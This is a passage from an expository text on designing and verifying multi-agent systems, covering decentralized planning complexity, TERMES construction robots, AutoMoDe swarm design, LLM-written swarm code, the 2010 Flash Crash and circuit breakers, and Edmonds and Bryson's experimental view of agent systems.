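Suppose two robots are pushing a box. Communicating takes time away from pushing, so each robot has to act for long stretches on what its own sensors detect. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, use this example to ask how much harder planning becomes when agents share a goal but not all their information.

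The model has a finite number of states. At each step, every agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The actions together determine a shared reward and the probability of each possible next state. An agent's policy specifies an action for every sequence of observations the agent could have received. The designer wants to know whether any combination of policies, one per agent, has an expected total reward of at least K over T steps.

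The number of combinations grows extremely fast. With two possible observations per step, an agent needs an action for each of 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵀ sequences. If there are two agents with two possible actions each, the numbers are:

| Steps | Observation sequences per agent | Possible pairs of policies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 268 million |
| 5 | 62 | about 2 × 10³⁷ |
| 10 | 2,046 | about 10¹²³² |

A single agent also has a huge number of policies, but it doesn't have to compare them all. It can summarise its observations as a probability for each state and work out the best action from those probabilities. With two agents this isn't enough, because one agent's best action also depends on what the other will do, which depends on observations the first agent never received. The designer therefore has to choose both policies together.

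Bernstein and colleagues proved that the problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, even when T is smaller than the number of states. NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and "complete" means as hard as any problem in the class. No method can therefore solve every case in polynomial time, which grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Any exact method will most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case, the growth rate in the last column of the table. For a single agent, exact methods need only exponential time.

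#### A tiling puzzle for two agents

The proof turns a puzzle into a task for two agents. The puzzle is to fill a grid of n by n squares with tiles of a few types, given which tile goes in the top left corner and which types may be next to each other. In the task, the environment shows each agent a randomly chosen square. Each agent chooses a tile for its square without knowing which square the other saw. They lose a point if they choose different tiles for the same square, the wrong tile for the corner, or a forbidden pair for neighbouring squares.

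The agents can be certain of never losing a point only if both use the same complete, correct tiling. Finding perfect policies for them therefore means solving the puzzle. An agent that saw both squares could choose two tiles that fit together without having a tiling.

The task is also much smaller than the puzzle. The environment reveals the positions one binary digit at a time, so a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares takes only 40 steps.

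Rules that are only good enough can be as hard to find as the best ones. The tiling proof shows this for tasks where "good enough" means never failing. Accepting a small loss does help when a task has no time limit. Finding the best policies is then undecidable, but *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gives a method that gets within any chosen margin of the best in finite time.

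Limiting how the agents interact can make the problem easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) considers agents whose observations together always reveal the full state. If each agent also affects and observes only its own part of the world, finding the best policies is NP-complete, which is still hard, but a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Giving the agents a goal state to reach does not alone make the problem easier.

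Designing one agent can be hard too. Wooldridge (2000), in *The Computational Complexity of Agent Design Problems*, studied how hard it is to decide whether any agent can succeed at a given task in a given environment. In an achievement task, the agent must reach one of a set of goal states, such as having delivered a parcel. In a maintenance task, it must avoid certain states, such as a collision. In the most general case, both problems are PSPACE-complete, which means a computer can solve them with a polynomial amount of memory but may need exponential time. Stewart, in *The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems*, later classified versions of these problems by the number of states and actions. Some can be solved in polynomial time, so the difficulty of design depends heavily on which version the designer faces.

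### TERMES

TERMES is a team of small robots that build structures from foam bricks. *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team* (Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal, 2014) presents it as a solution to the inverse problem of design. A user supplies the shape of the structure, and a program called the compiler turns it into a map with traffic rules. Any number of robots can then build the structure from the same map. They have no leader and coordinate by sensing which bricks are already in place. Biologists call this stigmergy, and termites appear to build their mounds in a similar way.

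The robots can climb up or down only one brick at a time, can place a brick only at the level they are standing on, and cannot push a brick into a gap directly between two others. If they added bricks wherever one was missing, they would soon create a cliff they couldn't climb or a gap they couldn't fill.

The map shows the structure from above, with the final height of each stack of bricks and arrows showing which way robots may travel between neighbouring stacks. Every robot enters at the same starting brick, follows the arrows and leaves at the edge of the structure. Where the path branches, a robot can take any branch it can climb.

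The compiler has to choose arrows that never form a loop and never point into a stack from opposite sides, since that could leave a gap between two bricks. Robots must also be able to get from the entrance to every stack, and from every stack to an exit, without climbing up or down more than one brick at a time. If the compiler finds no such arrangement, it rejects the structure.

#### The building rule

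The parents of a stack are the neighbouring stacks from which arrows lead to it, and its children are those to which arrows lead from it. Write h for a stack's current height and H for its final height, with the subscript 0 for the stack where the robot is. A robot carrying a brick may add it there if:

- the stack is unfinished (h₀ < H₀)
- every parent is taller than this stack or already finished (hᵢ > h₀ or hᵢ = Hᵢ)
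- every child is exactly as tall as this stack, except for children whose final height differs from this stack's by more than one, because robots never travel between those (hᵢ = h₀ or |Hᵢ − H₀| > 1).

The robot then moves forward to a child and places the brick behind it, on the stack it has just left.

Suppose that four stacks, S, A, B and C, form a line with final heights of 1, 2, 2 and 1. S is the starting brick, and the arrows run from S to C. The robots need five trips:

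| Trip | Brick added to | S | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | C | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

On the second trip, the robot reaches A, which still needs another brick. But B is empty, so adding one to A would create a two-brick drop that no robot could climb down. The third condition forbids this, so the robot goes on to B. On the fourth trip, the same condition prevents the robot from adding to B until C has a brick.

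The result is the same whether one robot makes all five trips or five robots make one each. The order is fixed here because there is only one path. In a structure with branches, the order can differ from run to run, but the finished structure is always the same.

#### Why the robots never get stuck

Werfel and colleagues proved that robots following this rule will correctly complete any structure for which the compiler finds a map. As part of the proof, they showed that the rule always allows at least one of the remaining bricks to be placed.

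If it did, each unfinished stack would be waiting for an unfinished neighbour, which would be waiting for another, and so on. The conditions imply that a stack only waits for a child lower than itself or a parent of the same height, so the height never increases along this chain. The chain could therefore return to an earlier stack only by going from parent to parent in a circle, which is impossible because the arrows form no loops. Since the number of stacks is finite, the chain must end at a stack that isn't waiting for anything, where a robot can add a brick.

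The proof works for any number of robots because each decision depends only on the heights of a stack and its neighbours, and because the robots keep far enough apart that no two change the same neighbourhood at once. Unlike the proofs about the alpha algorithm, it doesn't need a cutoff.

A guarantee can also cover a general pattern instead of an exact shape. With another of Werfel and colleagues' rules, robots build paths that branch at random, in places no one can predict. But a robot adds a brick only after checking that the surrounding area is empty, so the paths always stay far enough apart for robots to pass between them.

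#### How long it takes

The theorem establishes what these robots will build, but simulation is still needed to find out how long they will take. A robot does not know where bricks are missing, so it may cross the whole structure without finding a place for its brick. Deng, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *Compiler for Scalable Construction by the TERMES Robot Collective*, simulated a structure of 406 bricks in which robots took each branch with equal probability. Few robots went along the edges, where certain bricks had to be in place before others could be added. In one run, robots entered the structure almost 200,000 times before completing it. After Deng and colleagues adjusted the probabilities, the robots needed about 1,200 entries on average.

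A central controller that knew where every brick was could send robots straight to the gaps. Petersen (2014), in *Collective Construction by Termite-Inspired Robots*, found that such a controller would make no difference for structures with a single path. In a simulated structure of 341 bricks with many paths, independent robots placed the first half in about twice the optimal time but became much less efficient once the structure was about 60% complete. Petersen suggests letting independent robots build most of the structure and having a supervisor guide them near the end.

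### What makes the guarantee possible

TERMES can build only a restricted class of structures. Petersen lists five requirements:

- The structure consists of square bricks on a regular grid.
- Every brick rests on a stack of other bricks, so there are no overhangs.
- Robots never have to carry a brick right alongside a wall taller than the height at which they hold it.
- The entrance and at least one exit are on the lowest level, at the outer edge.
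- Robots can reach every part and leave again by steps of at most one brick.

The robots therefore can't build a tall tower without a staircase unless they can also remove bricks to take down a temporary staircase afterwards. Meeting the listed conditions is not always enough, either. Deng and colleagues show two structures that differ in a single location, but only one of them can be built. They knew of no simple way to describe which structures have a valid map, so finding out requires running the compiler.

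The original compiler tried different arrangements of arrows, which takes exponential time in the worst case. On some structures that cannot be built, this kind of search was still running after 24 hours. Deng and colleagues' compiler instead takes the finished structure apart virtually, starting at the exit. It removes a stack only if robots can get from there to the exit, the stack is not between two others that remain, and the remaining stacks stay connected. It can handle structures of up to a million bricks in about a minute. Deng and colleagues proved that every map it produces is valid. They believe, but did not prove, that TERMES cannot build the structures the compiler rejects.

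This is consistent with the results on how hard design is. The compiler does not look for the fastest way to build, and it can reject a structure. It accepts only a list of heights as a specification, so users cannot request something like Edmonds and Bryson's table of programs that halt. Most importantly, Werfel and colleagues designed the bricks, the robots and the rule together. The shared entrance lets robots work out their position by counting the bricks they cross, and nearby bricks give them enough information about the rest of the structure to build safely. Someone who has to control existing robots in an existing environment usually can't arrange things this way.

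TERMES is also a less direct counterexample to claims about emergence than it first appears. Every robot carries a map of the finished structure, so only the order of the work and who does it are emergent, and the designers deliberately left both open. A designer can therefore guarantee a collective result without planning each agent's actions, but TERMES doesn't show how to get a result that the agents have no description of.

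#### Tests with three robots

The proof assumes that robots never make mistakes. Petersen built three real ones, each 17.5 cm long, and about 50 bricks. In one test, the robots added the last four bricks to a partly built castle in 23 minutes. In another, they built an eight-brick trident from scratch in 31 minutes, although each robot had its own branch to build. The robots made no mistakes in either test, but a person had to supply a new brick each time a robot took one.

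In a longer test, one robot built the same three-brick staircase ten times in about four hours. Petersen had to correct a few minor errors by hand, such as the robot getting stuck while turning. Seven other errors were more serious, and the robot had to be switched off and returned to the start. Their causes included a low battery, dust on the sensors and a badly placed brick.

About 10% of brick placements were faulty. If faults were independent and nobody corrected them, the chance of placing eight bricks without a fault would be 0.9⁸, or about 43%. For 50 bricks it would be about 0.5%. A fault that creates a cliff can block a path for every robot, though not every fault would ruin a structure. The robots cannot detect whether they have attached a brick properly, and they cannot remove bricks. TERMES has passed verification, but it has been validated only for small structures on a smooth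 black floor in steady light.

Getting this far was still an achievement. Stéphane Magnenat, a robotics researcher at ETH Zürich, says in Rosen's article *Termite-inspired robots build structures without central command* that it is "not easy to combine everything and have it actually work". Petersen thinks the next step is to make the building rule itself tolerate errors, for example by letting robots build around an obstacle.

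### AutoMoDe: searching for rules in simulation

Most swarm designers have no compiler, and according to De Nicola and colleagues, they still usually program the individual robot and expect the right group behaviour to arise. Alternatively, a computer can try many sets of rules in simulation and keep the one that scores best. This requires only a simulator and a way to score the result, so it can be used for tasks about which nobody knows how to prove anything.

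The main weakness of designing swarms by search is the reality gap, the difference between simulation and reality that makes real robots perform worse than simulated ones. Real wheels slip, for example, and sensors of the same type give slightly different readings. Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2014) tried to reduce this problem in *AutoMoDe* by giving the search fewer rules to choose from.

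AutoMoDe builds its rules from modules that people wrote in advance. Some modules are behaviours and others are conditions for switching between them. A rule for gathering on a dark patch of floor might have a robot wander until it detects the patch, stop there, and start wandering again with a small probability. The computer chooses which modules to use, how to connect them and how to set their adjustable numbers. People can read the result because it is a finite state machine, a program that is always in one of a few states and switches between them under stated conditions.

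Francesca and colleagues compared this with EvoStick, which controls each robot with a neural network. The network calculates the robot's movements from its sensor readings using many adjustable numbers. EvoStick finds these numbers by artificial evolution, which Edmonds also used to breed GASP systems. Both methods designed software for e-pucks, small wheeled robots made for teaching. The robots had two tasks. In aggregation they had to gather in one place, and in foraging they had to collect items and take them to a nest.

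Each method was allowed 10,000, 50,000 or 200,000 simulation runs to produce a design. Because both methods involve chance, Francesca and colleagues used each one to produce 20 designs at each limit, then tested each design once on real robots. Testing a single design 20 times would have taken as many robot runs but shown less about the method, since that design might have been unusually good or bad.

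AutoMoDe's designs carried over to the real robots better than EvoStick's, which lost more of the performance they had shown in simulation.

#### Why less flexibility helped

The two methods also used different search procedures, so AutoMoDe's advantage might have come from its search procedure. To test this, Francesca and colleagues combined EvoStick's kind of neural network with AutoMoDe's procedure, F-race, which tests many candidates and drops those that perform worse. The combination did about as well as EvoStick at aggregation and slightly worse at foraging, both in simulation and on robots. F-race alone therefore does not explain AutoMoDe's advantage, but the experiment did not test whether F-race works especially well with modules.

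Francesca's doctoral thesis explains the result by comparing it with a familiar problem in machine learning. A very flexible model can fit its training data closely but do badly on new data, because it has also fitted accidental features of the data. Statisticians describe this with the equation

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is error that remains on average because the model is too simple to capture the real pattern. Variance measures how much the model's predictions change with the particular data used to fit it. More flexible models usually have less bias but more variance.

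In swarm design, the simulator plays the role of the training data. If simulated robots always bounce off walls at the same angle, a neural network could learn to use the bounce to steer towards the nest. The network would then score well in simulation but fail on real robots. Running more simulations would not prevent this, because every run contains the same flaw, and a longer search might even produce a network that relies on it more. AutoMoDe can't learn this behavior unless one of its modules allows it.

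This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of flexibility. The modules also contain people's knowledge of what works on a robot, which may have helped independently. A more direct test would vary the number of modules while keeping their quality the same.

The restriction also means that if no combination of modules can do a task, further searching will not help and somebody has to write a new module. Part of the design work is therefore still manual. A later chapter, also called *AutoMoDe* (2021), says that there is still no general method for designing the collective behaviour of swarms.

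TERMES and AutoMoDe both work by limiting the designer's options. TERMES limits the structures that a user can request, which makes a proof possible. AutoMoDe accepts any task that can be scored, but limits the rules the robots can follow. The performance of its designs has been measured, but there is no guarantee that they will work as well in a new arena or with a larger swarm. Because the designs are finite state machines, someone could try to verify them by model checking, but would face the same difficulties as with the alpha algorithm.

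### Rules written by language models

A language model can write a robot's program directly from a description of the task. In *Online automatic code generation for robot swarms* (2025), the robots organise themselves into a hierarchy, and the one at the top requests code from an external language model while the swarm is working. That robot adds the code to its own program and passes the new version to the robots directly connected to it, which pass it on until the whole swarm has it.

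The tests were a single demonstration with six real robots (four on the ground and two in the air) and 20 simulated runs with 34 robots. The real robots had to deal with two unknown obstacles, and the flying ones were tethered to the ceiling. The demonstration shows that the method can work on real robots, but not how often it does.

In one case, the language model removed the code that had let the top robot detect when others were stuck, and the swarm left some of them behind. A fault like this is easy to miss because the program may work until a robot gets stuck. The fault also spreads to every robot with the rest of the code.

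One precaution is to restrict what the language model can write, much as AutoMoDe restricts its search. *CommandSwarm* (2026) gives the model a list of permitted actions, and an ordinary program rejects any output that is malformed or uses an action not on the list before it can run. This blocks unsupported actions, but a program that uses only permitted actions can still leave a robot behind. So far, the method has been tested only in a simulator.

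## The market crash of 6 May 2010: rules that can be verified and a collapse that none of them states

In TERMES and AutoMoDe, the designers controlled every robot's program. An exchange controls only the rules for matching orders, and traders bring their own programs, which nobody else has seen. In the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5–6% in about four and a half minutes and regained most of the loss within about a quarter of an hour, with no news to explain either movement.

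The crash centred on the E-mini, a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The E-mini trades only on the electronic exchange of CME Group in Chicago. The exchange's computer keeps an order book, which lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. Orders at the best price trade first, and those at the same price trade in the sequence they arrived.

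### How the selling sped up

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is the official account, written by staff at two US regulators: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees futures. Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled the markets all day. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. The program sold the 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. The company had sold at least that many in a day once before, partly by hand and partly with programs that also considered price and time, and the first 75,000 had then taken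 more than five hours.

The first buyers included high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very rapidly and hold little for long, and arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. The high-frequency traders soon resold what they had bought, largely to one another. In 14 seconds just before the low point, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Every resale counted as volume, so it increased the number of contracts that Waddell & Reed's program would sell next.

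A simplified example shows when this feedback matters. Suppose that unrelated trading accounts for 20,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands k more times within the same minute. If Vₙ is the total volume in minute n, the program sells 0.09Vₙ₋₁ contracts in that minute, and

Vₙ = 20,000 + 0.09(1 + k)Vₙ₋₁.

Starting from a volume of 20,000, the program sells these numbers of contracts:

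| Minute | No resales | 4 resales each | 12 resales each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 1,962 | 2,610 | 3,906 |
| 3 | 1,977 | 2,975 | 6,370 |
| 4 | 1,978 | 3,139 | 9,253 |
| 5 | 1,978 | 3,212 | 12,626 |
| Time to sell 75,000 | 38 minutes | 24 minutes | 7 minutes |

With few resales, the pace of selling levels off. It keeps growing if 0.09(1 + k) is more than 1, which requires just over ten resales per contract. For a program that sold 5% of volume, the threshold would be 19 resales. Whether the pace keeps growing therefore depends on both the seller's percentage and the other traders' habits, so nobody could determine it by checking the seller's program alone.

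The real sale sped up, but less than in the last column. The program sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, roughly 2,600 a minute, and the other 40,000 at more than twice that rate. But most of this faster selling came after prices had begun to recover, so the pace of the sale alone cannot explain the fall. The number of willing buyers also mattered. At 2:45:28, the E-mini order book contained offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

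At that moment an automatic safeguard called Stop Logic paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Stop orders are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level, and one such sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. Stop Logic pauses trading when a chain of these sales would move the price by more than a fixed amount, which was 6 index points for the E-mini. During the pause traders could still place, change or cancel orders. An auction then set a new starting price, and by 3:08 the E-mini had almost returned to its price before the fall.

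Some individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at about $40 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49, and at over $39 again by 2:50. Prices like one cent came from "stub quotes", placeholder offers that dealers did not expect anyone to accept. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

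### Competing explanations

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market*, examined the trades of more than 15,000 E-mini accounts and classed 16 of them as high-frequency traders, the group many people blamed for the crash. Together, these 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far fewer than the 75,000 for sale. While prices fell, the usual relationship between holdings and price did not change significantly for the high-frequency traders, but it did for slower intermediaries, which Kirilenko and colleagues call market makers.

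The high-frequency traders may still have done harm. Shortly before the pause, as the price dropped sharply, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier. In his slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, Kyle says that their purchases first slowed the fall and their later sales made it worse, though their holdings were too small to have caused or prevented the crash. A trading rule that does little harm on an ordinary day can do more when few buyers are left. This research does not independently support the official account, because the regulators' staff relied partly on an early version of it.

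Critics of the official account doubt that Waddell & Reed's sale was large enough to matter. CME Group (2010) told a Senate committee that traders exchanged 5.7 million of these contracts that day, so the sale of 75,000 was only 1.3% of the total. Clearfield and Weatherall argue in *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* (2015) that such firms may make dozens or hundreds of similar trades a year without trouble. Their argument understates how unusual the sale was, since the regulators found that it produced the largest one-day change in any trader's position that year. But the company's earlier sale of the same size caused no crash, so size alone does not explain this one.

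Another dispute concerns how the program sold. The market-data company Nanex argued that the program placed only orders that waited for buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen, who had the seller's records, found that about half of its orders were market orders, which accept the best price available. Their 2019 paper, *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, attributes the crash instead to a breakdown in arbitrage between exchanges. Arbitrageurs normally keep prices in line across exchanges, so a seller on one exchange indirectly reaches buyers on the others. If arbitrage stops, the seller can reach only the buyers on that exchange. An article in INSEAD Knowledge on this research reports that prices went out of line just before the crash, and that the shares affected first were the first to crash. This timing fits the explanation, but a market already under strain could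 produce the same pattern.

#### The spoofing case

In April 2015, police in London arrested the futures trader Navinder Singh Sarao on US charges. Prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means misleading others about supply or demand by placing orders without intending to trade. He allegedly made $40 million this way and helped cause the crash (Peterson, 2015, *More on "Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?"*). Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his plea does not establish that his orders caused the crash.

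Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, think it highly unlikely that spoofing caused the crash. In the hour before it, they found a growing excess of sell orders priced too far from the market to trade, which fits the charge of spoofing. But on the days they studied, such an excess had little or no relationship with later price movements. They prefer the regulators' explanation, but say they cannot rule out that some programs reacted to the distant orders and drove other traders away.

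Aldrich and colleagues also found that reports of trades in a large fund tracking the S&P 500 arrived later and later from about the time the fall began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. The five-second pause had ended only shortly before. Traders may have returned because of the pause, because they could now recognise out-of-date prices, or both. The delays may also have been only a symptom of heavy trading, and the researchers call this part of their work preliminary.

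Investigators agree on much of what happened but still disagree about which parts were necessary to the outcome. Rerunning the afternoon without Waddell & Reed, Sarao or the pause would help settle these disputes. The Music Lab researchers could compare eight worlds, but the crash happened only once, and Aldrich and colleagues point out that analysts do not have the trading programs they would need to reconstruct it.

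### Four kinds of market property

The exchange's matching rules can be verified even though its traders are unpredictable. Inverso and colleagues explain why by dividing a market's properties into four classes.

The matching rules guarantee some core properties. For example, once the exchange has processed the orders it has received, the highest offer to buy is always below the lowest offer to sell. This is true of an empty order book. Suppose it is also true when a new buy order arrives at price p. The exchange matches the order with the cheapest offers to sell, as long as they cost p or less. If this uses up the new order, the remaining offers to sell are no cheaper than before, and no new offer to buy has joined the book. If part of the order is left over, every remaining offer to sell costs more than p, so the leftover part can join the book at p. The same argument works in reverse for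 a new sell order, and cancelling an order cannot close the gap, so the property always holds.

The proof doesn't refer to the traders, so it holds for any number of them, whatever their strategies, and there is no need to check the billions of sequences in which even four traders can act. For the same reason, the property guarantees little. A trade in Accenture at one cent obeys the matching rules if nobody is bidding more.

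Strategic properties concern what traders have reason to do under the rules. One example is how much "sniping" takes place. Suppose a trader has offered to sell at $101 when news raises the value to $103. The trader tries to cancel the offer while faster traders try to buy at the old price, and the exchange processes whichever message arrives first. The matching rules make sniping possible, but it happens only if somebody is fast enough and finds it profitable. Kirilenko and colleagues found signs of it in the E-mini. On the three days before the crash, high-frequency traders made about 34% of all purchases that accepted the lowest existing offer, but about 58% of the last 100 before that price rose. Sniping would produce this pattern, but the data did not include failed attempts to trade and so could not show the races themselves.

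Market-quality properties describe how well the whole market works. One is depth, the number of contracts people are offering to buy or sell. On 6 May, the matching rules did not change between the morning and 2:45 p.m., but over 99% of the E-mini's buying depth disappeared in that time. The rules did not require anyone to keep an offer in the book.

The last class consists of regularities that researchers have observed in market data. According to the square-root law, an order of total size Q moves the price on average by an amount proportional to √Q, so an order four times as large moves it about twice as far. Inverso and colleagues report that the effect appears to depend only weakly on how the trader spreads the order over time. That makes the contrast between Waddell & Reed's two sales, one lasting hours and the other minutes, surprising. A single crash does not refute a law about averages,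 but the law would have been a poor guide to the risk that afternoon. It also summarises past trading, and could change if traders behaved differently.

A regulator who wants to prevent another crash is therefore trying to control the second and third classes by changing rules that directly guarantee only the first.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker pauses trading when prices move too far or too fast. Its designer doesn't have to know why prices are moving. The five-second pause would have come at the same point whether the selling was due to Waddell & Reed, Sarao or a programming error.

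The Flash Crash offers some evidence that pauses help. The E-mini stopped falling when trading resumed after its pause, while shares such as Accenture, which had no similar pause, kept falling. But the E-mini also had far more traders, and the labels on the late price reports are still a possible cause of its recovery.

The SEC and the exchanges soon extended the idea to individual shares. Under a trial in 2010, trading in an S&P 500 share stopped for five minutes if its price moved by 10% or more within five minutes. They later replaced this with "limit up-limit down", which prevents trades outside a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. This rule would have blocked a one-cent trade in Accenture. It is easy to specify and check because it depends only on recent prices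 and the time.

#### The halts of 24 August 2015

The combined effect of many such rules was harder to foresee. On 24 August 2015, after steep falls in China, US share prices dropped sharply at the opening, and SEC staff later counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded products. Most of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares but trade like a single share. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of what it owns. If the fund looks cheap, they buy it and sell the shares it holds.

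This becomes risky when some of the shares have stopped trading, because the arbitrageur can't sell them or be sure what they are worth. A halt in the fund itself is also risky, since it may leave the arbitrageur unable to get out of the trade. Some funds fell far below the value of their holdings that morning, and some stopped trading several times. Many shares also opened late and the market was already falling fast, but the halts added to the problem by interfering with the trading that would normally have corrected the prices. Each halt worked as specified, but the rule for halting one share did not account for its connection to hundreds of others.

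Pausing the whole market at once avoids that problem but can create another. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes if a leading index moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%. The index reached both limits on the first day and again three days later, when it hit the second within minutes of the first pause ending. The authorities then suspended the rule. People who expected the market to close probably hurried to sell while they could, which brought the closure nearer. Prices were also falling for other reasons, so these two days do not prove this, but they show that traders may respond to a circuit breaker before it takes effect.

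Even a well-designed circuit breaker does not remove the causes of a crash. In *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, Madhavan (2012) found that the division of trading among many venues helped explain which prices moved most. He expected the new rules to limit such disruptions but thought a different trigger could still cause another crash.

### Frequent batch auctions

Frequent batch auctions, which Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed in 2015, change the matching rules to remove the reward for being slightly faster than everyone else. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and treats them as simultaneous instead of processing each one as it arrives. It then finds the price at which the amounts people want to buy and sell match, and makes every trade in the batch at that price.

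In the sniping example, the trader who offered to sell at $101 now has until the end of the interval to cancel. If the trader is too slow, several faster traders may try to buy. The exchange no longer favours the one whose order arrived first, so they have to outbid one another, which pushes the price towards the new value of $103. Being faster helps only if the news comes so late in the interval that fast traders can react before it ends and slower ones can't. With an advantage of 0.1 milliseconds and an interval of 100 milliseconds, that happens about 0.1% of the time. This conclusion follows from the rules and does not require predicting anyone's strategy in detail.

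The benefits to ordinary investors are harder to establish because they depend on market quality. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) measured races on the London Stock Exchange using messages that included failed attempts to trade. Each large company's shares had about one race a minute, and races accounted for about 20% of trading volume. They estimated that eliminating these races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%. This is good evidence that races are common and costly, but they calculated the saving from a market without batch auctions, and it does not account for ways traders might adapt to the new rules.

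Evidence from actual auctions is less clear. The Taiwan Stock Exchange matched orders in batches every few seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. A simple comparison of the months before and after would be misleading because the pandemic was disrupting markets everywhere. If only one exchange adopts batch auctions, it also cannot end speed races on the others. Its prices may be slightly out of date between auctions, which fast traders on other exchanges can exploit.

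It is doubtful whether batch auctions would have prevented the Flash Crash. Waddell & Reed's program could still have sold 9% of the volume in each batch, other traders could still have resold the contracts in the next one, and nobody would have had to keep offering to buy. Inverso and colleagues list improved stability only as an arguable benefit. However, the E-mini stopped falling after a five-second pause in which the exchange collected orders and then set a single price for them. This was in effect one batch auction, but we cannot tell from that afternoon whether the auction helped or the traders only needed the pause.

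## The proposal to treat agent systems as an experimental science

China's stock exchanges could easily have checked that their circuit breaker stopped trading at each of its two limits, but that check would not have told them that traders might hurry to sell before the second. Edmonds and Bryson expect surprises like this whenever someone installs a program among other programs and people. In the second half of the paper that contains their undecidability proofs, they propose that engineers learn what an agent system does mainly by experiment, as scientists do with natural systems.

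### Goals, specifications and use

Edmonds and Bryson divide the standard way of building software into three stages, in which engineers agree on the goals, write a specification that would achieve them, and build a system that meets the specification. Each stage can fail on its own. The goals may be wrong for where people will use the system, or a system that meets the specification may not achieve the goals. Verification deals only with the third kind of failure, in which the system does not meet the specification.

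They accept that this approach works well in simple, stable situations that people can analyse. But they think such situations are becoming rare and most systems are now "messy". A messy system changes quickly and unpredictably, serves several purposes at once, interacts with outsiders, and has no single designer.

People also adapt to whatever system is installed. Suppose a spam filter has to block every message containing the word "lottery". Using it prompts spammers to write "l0ttery" instead, so the filter still meets its specification but no longer keeps out spam. Edmonds and Bryson expect the same of almost any program for detecting fraud.

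A broader specification, such as "block unwanted mail in whatever form it comes", would not go out of date, but nobody could show that a program meets it. Engineers can easily check a program against a narrow specification, but they cannot be sure that meeting it achieves the goal. Adding intermediate levels between the goal and the program does not remove the problem, because each step can introduce an error. If engineers were 95% sure of each of five independent steps, they could be only about 77% sure of all five.

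This is a good argument against writing a specification once and then relying on it. It is weaker against specifications in general, since the designer of the spam filter can revise the rule every week. Some requirements also hardly change, such as the requirement that warehouse robots not collide. And traders cannot change their strategies in a way that invalidates the proof that an exchange's highest offer to buy stays below its lowest offer to sell.

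### Three kinds of complexity

Edmonds and Bryson distinguish three reasons why a system may be hard to understand. A system is syntactically complex if there is no easy way to get from its initial set-up to its behaviour, so that one has to run it. They cite many cellular automata and the programs that computers use to produce random-looking numbers. A very small program of the second kind multiplies a number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 1, it gives

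1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, …

Every fourth number in the sequence goes up by 4 (1, 5, 9, 13), with 0 following 15, even though the sequence looks irregular. Larger generators of this type have similar shortcuts, which can be used to jump a million steps ahead with about 20 calculations. Random-looking output is therefore poor evidence that a system is syntactically complex, just as pictures were poor evidence that cellular automata are irreducible.

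A system is semantically complex if every formal description of it leaves something out. A stock market is an example, because trading firms keep their programs secret and nobody could assemble the complete code. Researchers instead use several partial models. One may describe ordinary trading well, but they need another for an afternoon when most buyers have left.

Analytic complexity means that dividing the system into independent parts loses some of its behaviour. Suppose a hospital installs a booking program that gives urgent patients the first appointments. Tested alone, the program does this correctly. But the staff notice that patients marked "urgent" are seen sooner, so they mark more patients that way, and the truly urgent ones wait longer. This behaviour arises only when the program and the staff interact.

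Syntactic and semantic complexity can occur separately. Rule 110 is syntactically complex, since it is hard to predict from some starting rows, but its complete rule fits in a sentence, so it is not semantically complex in any obvious way. A faster computer helps with syntactic complexity but not with semantic complexity, because it cannot reveal a trading firm's secret code or how hospital staff will react.

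### The design as a hypothesis

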